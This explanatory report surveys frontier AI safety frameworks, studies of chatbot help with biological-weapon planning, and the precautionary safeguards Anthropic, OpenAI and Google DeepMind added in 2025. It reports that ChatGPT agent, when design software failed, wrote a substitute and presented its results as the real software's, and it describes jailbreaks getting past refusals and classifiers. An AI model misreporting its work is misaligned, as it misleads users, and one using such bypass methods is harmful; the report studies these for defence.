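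Such a test would be slow and expensive, but a pass would be hard to dismiss. A developer could rely on cheaper tests until its models began to pass them, and it would then already know which experiment to run next. OpenAI's deep dives can include laboratory studies, which come closest to the idea, but its framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide when to ask for one.

### What the revisions changed

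Companies revised these frameworks often, and many of the changes made them more flexible. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. It correctly said that capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, but the promise had also forced it to plan ahead.

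On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the main danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but the timing was poor, since Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections for the first time eight days later.

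The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Under an earlier edition, the company could store or release a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards, though temporary measures were allowed if the safeguards were late. Version 3.0 replaced that rule with the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for everyone.

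Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, but only for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would not be covered. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

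OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, and it drew more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The comparison with the old limit makes the change sound larger than it was, because that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new High threshold describes what a model can do without them.

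The allowance for rivals loosens OpenAI's framework, but it comes with conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework has a looser version, which lets staff consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

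Critics also objected to what OpenAI left out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called its argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through usage rules and misuse investigations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the more basic complaint that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The post also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical models.

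That second point became urgent sooner than OpenAI had planned, because it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned. OpenAI had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

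So the threshold did impose a significant burden. But OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical safeguards and decided within four weeks that it had met it. There was also a dispute over who was doing this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

Google DeepMind's latest revision had a warmer reception. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. It found the new governance section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The same criticism applies to much of the other three frameworks.

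### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now add some outside accountability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, explain important changes and report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must set risk tiers, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, leave safety margins, and report to the EU's AI Office on their models. Both sets of rules let companies choose most of their own thresholds, and the United States still has no federal equivalent, though bills are pending. But the rules cover more than some companies had chosen to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion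 in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the company's own definition. It also includes harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing beforehand.

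## The first measurements of biological assistance, 2024 to early 2025

When companies wrote their first frameworks in late 2023, nobody had properly measured how much a chatbot would help someone plan a biological attack compared with a search engine. The MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group, and Anthropic had relied on expert judgement. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled study. Later models have surpassed all the results from this period, but the details still matter because people drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers, and some of those disagreements continue.

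### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI recruited 100 people for its study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Fifty participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25.

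Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of a weapons project. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions about different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. Graders who did not know which answers were written with GPT-4's help scored them from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the practical details needed to carry out those steps).

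| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | A research version that answered risky questions directly | The standard version, with its refusals |
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

The experts' accuracy improved over three times as much as the students', but this doesn't show that experts benefit more from a chatbot, because the two groups used different versions. The students spent some of their time trying to get past refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the study provides little evidence about true beginners.

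OpenAI called the uplift "at most" mild for several reasons. None of the differences was statistically significant by the test it used. OpenAI also did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, and a good written answer still leaves all the laboratory work to do. Part of the gain in completeness may reflect chatbots' habit of writing long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. GPT-4 did not save people time or lead them to new ideas.

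The study may also have understated the danger, because participants worked alone and GPT-4 could not browse the web or analyse data.

OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. OpenAI reasoned that since bioterrorism is still rare, the main obstacle was probably something other than information, such as laboratory access or expertise. That is plausible, but bioterrorism could also be rare because very few people want to attempt it.

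### The dispute over statistical significance

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a false positive. If a chatbot made no difference and researchers made 20 independent comparisons, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

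OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five questions, analyzing experts and students separately. Correcting for these 50 comparisons would lower the cut-off for statistical significance from 5% to 0.1%. With only 25 people in each condition, an effect would have to be very large to meet that standard. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

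Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote should have been the main result. The correction is meant for researchers who make many comparisons without a hypothesis and report whichever one works, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had under-reported a real effect, probably by accident.

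Marcus also pointed out that on all five questions, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He considered this significant too, because the chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32. On one question, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

Marcus is right about the main test. The coin comparison is weaker, because the same 50 experts answered all five questions. If the GPT-4 half happened to include a few more capable people, it could have scored higher on every question for that reason alone. Four people against one is also too small a difference to support much of a conclusion.

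OpenAI had itself pointed out that standard significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, although in an early-warning system it can be much worse to miss a real danger. It used a strict test anyway, and Marcus complained that the press had reported the result as reassuring. GPT-4 probably helped biologists write somewhat better answers, but no significance test can settle whether a gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale matters. Marcus wanted a larger study of experts with a single test chosen in advance.

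### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three played non-state attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. RAND ran the study with two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which it did not name.

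Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biology and security scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scored 9 for security and 1 for biology would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. This is sensible because an attack with unworkable biology fails however well the attackers have planned the rest.

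The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without them averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant. None of the plans was good enough to work. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could assist with.

The study was too small to support so firm a conclusion. Only four teams had the internet alone, and their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The margin of error, calculated from RAND's published scores, is about one point either way, so the chatbots could have lowered the average plan's score by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.8. A 0.8-point gain would be close to the accuracy gain of OpenAI's experts, although OpenAI used a different scale and task. The two studies therefore conflict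 less than their headlines suggest.

Refusals also make the result hard to interpret. One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google, even though Mouton and colleagues had given them some guidance on jailbreaks. The other answered more readily, but only in small pieces that teams had to check. RAND had measured what people could get from two guarded products in 2023, so its result offers little reassurance about a model whose refusals someone has removed. OpenAI avoided this problem for its experts only because it could give them a version of its model that outsiders could not get.

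RAND added three more teams in one of the scenarios. Two of them knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The other team, which was skilled at jailbreaking, came first. RAND attributed this result to the team's careful reading of published research, not to its chatbot. Only four experts graded that team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

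In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) concluded from this that the people on a team probably matter more than whether they have a chatbot. Walsh also thought both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND had tested plans and OpenAI access to information, but both described their results as if they had measured the danger of an actual weapon. Walsh saw a difficulty in choosing who should do such work, because a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, while an independent group may not be able to get an unrestricted model.

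### The Virology Capabilities Test

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so testers also use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, graded the same way for every model, which makes models easy to compare. But if the answers are on the internet, a model may score highly only because they were in its training data.

Researchers mainly from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the test has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong, some of which rely on images. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the questions, choosing problems whose answers are hard to find with a web search and depend on practical knowledge people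 pick up in a laboratory.

Virologists answering questions within their own specialties averaged 22.1% on the test, a figure TIME's *New Lab Partner* also reported. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 43.8%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on the same questions that virologist had faced, and it did better than 94% of them. All but one of the leading models they tested beat the average expert.

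The experts' low score shows how narrow the questions are. A virologist can know one technique very well and still be unable to explain a failure in another, even within the same specialty. A model's broad knowledge is a large advantage on a test like this. It would also help someone who needed advice on many techniques, so the result is more than an artefact of the test.

The test covers only the part of practical skill that someone can express in words or a picture, so the result doesn't show that o3 would be twice as useful as a virologist in a laboratory. The expert who writes a question has already chosen the details that matter and given them to the model. A beginner would have to notice those details, describe them correctly, and then carry out the advice by hand.

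The rate of improvement is better evidence for an early warning than any single score. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 through eight biology tests, ten times each. The best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold over that period. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests, including one on cloning (copying pieces of DNA).

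The test's developers recommended that companies keep such skills out of their public products and offer them only to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. The Center for AI Safety reported that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, added safeguards because of the test. That seems a reasonable response to worrying but incomplete evidence, since it didn't require proof that a chatbot could guide a beginner through the real work.

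### Anthropic's review of March 2025

By March 2025, Claude had overtaken the experts on this virology test. Anthropic's review that month covered tests of four successive model releases and showed that Claude's biology skills were more uneven than that one score suggested. On another set of laboratory questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model, was close to human experts at understanding protocols and working with DNA and protein sequences. It was better than the experts at planning cloning work but worse at reading scientific figures.

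The participants in the small planning exercise were Anthropic employees and people from an outside company, Sepal AI. They answered written questions about acquiring and planning to use a biological weapon. Claude helped novices somewhat, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes. Some participants had a preview version that was less likely to refuse, which made this a better test of the underlying model than RAND's.

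Outside biodefence experts who questioned Anthropic's model disagreed about how worrying it was. Some saw improvement in its knowledge of certain parts of a weapons project, while others thought its answers contained too many serious errors for an attack to succeed. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

The critical mistakes in the novices' plans are evidence of safety, but they may not provide much warning. A plan fails if a single essential step is wrong, so a model could improve from eight essential errors to two without producing a workable plan, then produce one after another modest improvement. This is why the higher scores among Claude's users mattered even though all their plans failed.

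In February 2025, a controlled trial suggested that the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons, according to Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which draws on a TIME investigation. Five members of Anthropic's testing team, who were away at a conference, spent hours going over the results in a hotel room and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days but did not mention the delay in its review the following month.

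### The case that the evidence is thin

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the research and found little to support the popular alarm. It identified four studies of people using chatbots for help in causing biological harm: the MIT exercise, RAND's, OpenAI's, and a trial that Anthropic had mentioned when it released Claude 3. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants, and RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect. Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four studies, so the studies were not fully independent.

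Peppin and colleagues' main objection would stand even if chatbots clearly helped with planning, because an attacker must also get materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work, and release the result. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no experiment that had traced a chatbot's help through to these later stages. Until someone did that, they argued, a higher score on a written plan would be weak evidence about the chance of an attack.

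This is a fair account of what researchers had shown by 2024, but it leans too heavily on studies that were unlikely to detect a moderate effect. RAND's margin of error was wide, and OpenAI's result depended on the choice of statistical test. Failing to find an effect in studies like these is weak evidence that there is none.

Part of the argument is also dated. Peppin and colleagues wanted more attention on AI tools built specifically for biology, such as those that design proteins, but thought the expertise needed to use them confined the danger mostly to states and sophisticated groups. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues found that general-purpose AI agents could begin to operate such tools for a user, which could reduce the expertise needed. However, they tested only first interactions with the tools and called for further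 tests of what agents could design.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) took almost the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. This claim also goes further than the evidence, because examples can show that a model gives useful guidance but not how often people would succeed by following it.

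Peppin and colleagues were more cautious than some of the people who cite them. They wrote that dismissing the danger would be "irresponsible" and described it as a future risk that needed continual testing, which is compatible with preparing for stronger models. They differ from developers who follow this strategy on how much to do before the evidence is good. Peppin and colleagues wanted policymakers to put better threat models and experiments first, while these developers start on safeguards at the same time.

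### The case that the tests were too easy

Luca Righetti had made a different complaint in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, first published in August 2024. Righetti agreed that the existing tests could not show that a model was dangerous, but worried about what would happen once models began to pass them.

It is reassuring when a model fails a biology test, but a pass only leads to a harder test. If a model does well on an exam, sceptics can reply that it has only memorised facts, so testers write questions that nobody can answer with a search engine. The UK's AI Safety Institute had done this, and the best models did as well as PhD students who could spend an hour on each question and look things up. Sceptics can then say that laboratory work requires solving practical problems. When models pass a test of that, sceptics can object that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask.

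Righetti predicted that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test then in existence, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. The first part of this prediction nearly came true within a year. In 2024 Righetti could cite a laboratory troubleshooting test on which models did far worse than PhD researchers, although the researchers had been allowed tools that the models lacked. By April 2025, o3 had outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting in their own fields. The paper that Peppin and colleagues published at a conference that June still described the danger as lying in the future.

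Righetti proposed starting with the experiment that would convince a sceptic and working backwards. Ideally, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in a secure laboratory, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000 and perhaps three months. Karnofsky's "limit evals" are based on the same idea, and researchers have since run smaller laboratory trials.

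Such a trial would answer Peppin and colleagues' objection about the later links in the chain. The two criticisms overlap more than they seem to, since both are arguments for tests closer to the physical work. But if a trial takes many months to prepare and run, the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. One reader of Righetti's post therefore preferred a series of tests matched to different levels of danger, so that a developer could add some protections before the final experiment was over.

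Another reader, who had learned some basic laboratory techniques as a high-school intern, doubted that laboratory skill was much of a barrier. If that is right, waiting until an AI model can turn a complete beginner into a competent laboratory worker would be too high a threshold, because plenty of people with scientific training need much less help. A third reader asked what it would mean if both groups succeeded. Righetti replied that this would be bad news about biology, but that safeguards on AI models would not be the way to fix it.

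Even after the ideal trial, someone would have to decide what share of novices must succeed to justify drastic action. Righetti asked whether it should be 5% or 50%, but did not offer an answer. OpenAI had faced a smaller version of this problem when it chose a score of 8 out of 10 as its level of concern, and it admitted that setting such thresholds was difficult.

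## Safeguards switched on as a precaution, 2025

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers justified releasing new models with tests showing that the models were below the level of concern for weapons. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that it could no longer confidently say was below that level. None of them had shown that its model was dangerous, but all three added safeguards, which they described as a precaution.

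### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to strengthen its safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was still below the company's threshold for known weapons but getting closer, so Anthropic chose to give its next top model AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, even if nobody had established that they were necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready early and expected the first version to need a lot of fixing.

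That next model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the release, covers the tests of both. Testers examined versions of the models from several points in training, including some without safety training, and reported to the company's leaders the highest scores any version reached. This was cautious, because different versions did best in different subjects.

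The planning trial is probably the clearest evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

| | Average score | Uplift over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
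| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times, and significantly higher at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times. People using it scored 63%, and a score of 70% would have reached that limit. Every participant still made critical mistakes, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

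That was the right way to read such a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both groups, so the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (with scores of 50% and 38%) to more than six times (with 76% and 12%). The trend was also worrying, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given an uplift of 1.53 times only a few months earlier.

The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as evidence of it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, with five attempts at each. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and short of the 27 that would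 have caused concern. Anthropic gave little weight to that result because the human grading was unreliable.

Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for its next top model, so the tests mattered more for deciding whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4, which concerns helping state weapons programmes, and whether Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic concluded from the tests that neither did. The case for Sonnet 4 was less secure than it looked, because its scores on the virology tasks, 55% and 64%, were too high to rule out the danger by themselves. The people in the planning trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

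Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional". It had not determined that the model was over the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was not. When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February of that year, it still applied the protections to its most capable model, by then Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

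### ChatGPT agent

Four weeks after Opus 4's release, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold, at which a model could help novices create known threats. It acknowledged that its tests relied on assumptions about weapons-making that are hard to check, but thought it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. In *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official told Axios that the company basically needed "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

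On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI conceded in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together bring a model past it.

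The test results fit that description. On one set of virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but not the median expert. Its main advantage was finding and combining sources. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

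Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could turn days of research into minutes, particularly for people who already had laboratory experience. But some of its errors could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months. When the agent failed to run design software in a SecureBio test, it wrote its own substitute and presented the results as if they came from the real software, which an expert might notice but a novice probably wouldn't.

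OpenAI had placed o3 below High, but it is hard to see how it had ruled out the danger for o3 if it could not do so for ChatGPT agent. The two models performed about equally well on tasks that needed little searching, and o3 had already beaten most virologists at troubleshooting in their own fields. The lower rating mattered less than it might have, because o3 already had an early version of the new safeguards.

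*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI said it was also acting as a precaution, without such evidence, when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind reached a similar point on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that works on several possible answers at once. The model met the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, an early warning set out in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

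Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to give meaningful help at some stages of some routes to harm. The model scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests, and its answers to open questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google DeepMind said it needed to study the model further before deciding whether it had reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime. The company kept its threat models secret, so outsiders could not judge how close the model was to that level.

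### How the safeguards work

All three companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Jailbreaks can get round refusals, so Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers on the main model's inputs and outputs.

Anthropic starts with written rules, called a constitution, that describe prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but are close to prohibited ones, and uses that are clearly fine. For example, a question about why vaccines work would be clearly fine, while a request for detailed advice on an experiment with a virus might fall into the middle group. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trains a language model on them to block the harmful ones and allow the rest. Artificial examples are useful because real requests from would-be attackers are rare, and the company can generate as many examples as it needs.

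Checking every conversation takes extra computing power, though Anthropic described the increase as moderate. OpenAI checks in two stages. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the answer is safe to show the user. The reasoning model therefore runs only on the small share of conversations that might need it.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests. OpenAI's first stage caught 96% of biology-related content in tests. On a set of difficult examples, its second stage caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the content it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. The proportion of flagged content that is harmless could be quite different in everyday use, because dangerous requests are much rarer and most harmless ones are easier to recognise.

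To get a dangerous answer, a user has to get past both the model's training and the classifiers. On difficult prompts written by biologists, ChatGPT agent answered safely 88% of the time without the classifiers. If the two layers failed independently, 2% to 3% of such prompts would still get a dangerous answer. The true figure could be higher, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. It could also be lower, because OpenAI built the classifier's test partly from jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Either way, the published figures do not demonstrate "near perfection".

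Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes safeguards meant to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic did not claim they would stop every attempt. It assumed that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole subject.

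In a public challenge, Anthropic tested an earlier classifier designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The classifier on Opus 4 was smaller, and Anthropic wanted it to block fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to get past.

Other measures deal with what the classifiers miss. Slower but more powerful systems review conversations afterwards. OpenAI can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Anthropic hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and pays bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Someone who needs 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour from the top bounty.

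After learning of a jailbreak, Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, but deploying it can take days. In an experiment, such retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to about 0.5%. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, which would seriously inconvenience a biologist.

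Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Such limited access could seriously disrupt an attacker who needed regular help for months. The safeguards would protect much less against someone who needed only an afternoon of help, and Anthropic acknowledged that they offered less assurance in that case.

Account checks let researchers do work that the classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, then exempts it from some of the blocking. OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme in July. It planned to give vetted users detailed answers on dual-use topics but to keep blocking requests for help with weapons.

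None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights. Anthropic's security programme for Opus 4 included more than 100 controls. Employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and that access expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If, hypothetically, the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day without raising an alarm, stealing them unnoticed would take 100 days. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary, and ASL-3 does not aim to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

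### Which safeguards were ready early

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its most important safeguard, the new classifiers, in a bug bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that did not require them. It had already described the two-person rule for access to weights in July 2023. The limits on outgoing data were newer and less developed.

OpenAI used its early safeguards on o3 to improve its monitoring systems and fix problems in its human reviews. Google DeepMind's protection of model weights already met the level its framework required, the second of five on RAND's scale. The company added further safeguards against misuse after Deep Think reached the alert threshold.

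All three companies therefore had at least some protections in place before they had evidence that a model needed them. But nobody can be certain the protections came in time, because the tests could not show which model first crossed the threshold, if any had.

### How much the tests could show

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) examined what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

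Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to full marks on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it covers practical problems. They were less impressed by a test in which models look for errors that its designers have added to published laboratory protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version.

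Other tests were hard to interpret because developers published so little about them. In Anthropic's planning trial, a fivefold uplift over the internet group's 25% would mean a score of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether such a score was possible. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, but publishing the maximum score seems unlikely to help an attacker.

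Comparing companies was also difficult. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how its o4-mini model would do in Anthropic's planning trial, for example, although Ho and Berg thought it was about as capable as Opus 4. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Ho and Berg noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find.

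Their most basic objection, which Peppin and colleagues had also raised, was that the tests barely covered physical work. Anthropic had run a small laboratory trial in 2024 and found no sign that Claude helped. But only eight people took part, the tasks were basic, and even those with only the internet did surprisingly well. The trial therefore provides little evidence about uplift, although it weakly suggests that laboratory skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics think.

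Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in switching on its safeguards. The tests had made it plausible enough that Opus 4 was dangerous for the company to be unable to rule it out, though they had not shown that it was.

Anthropic's decision to switch on the safeguards as a precaution seems right, mainly because their downsides were small compared with the harm they might prevent. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic wasted some money and computing power, and some biologists faced unnecessary refusals. If it was dangerous, releasing it without the safeguards could have contributed to a catastrophe. This argument would be weaker for a precaution with much larger downsides, such as stopping development.

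Temporary precautions could also become permanent by default. As models become too capable for existing tests to clear them, a developer will be unable to rule out the danger for each new model, whether or not it is really dangerous. Harder tests are the obvious remedy, and Ho and Berg suggested that developers could run laboratory studies regularly, perhaps every six months. But they warned that these could also mislead. A study might overestimate uplift if the task were too simple or the laboratory already had everything a novice needed, and underestimate it if participants had much less time and motivation than a real attacker.

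## Open-weight models and the time before a capability spreads, 2023 to 2026

The classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI switched on in 2025 run on the companies' own servers, so they don't cover models that people run elsewhere. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can often easily remove its refusals, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute.

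Keeping today's best weights secret would only delay the spread of their capabilities, because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Powerful models also get easier to run. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

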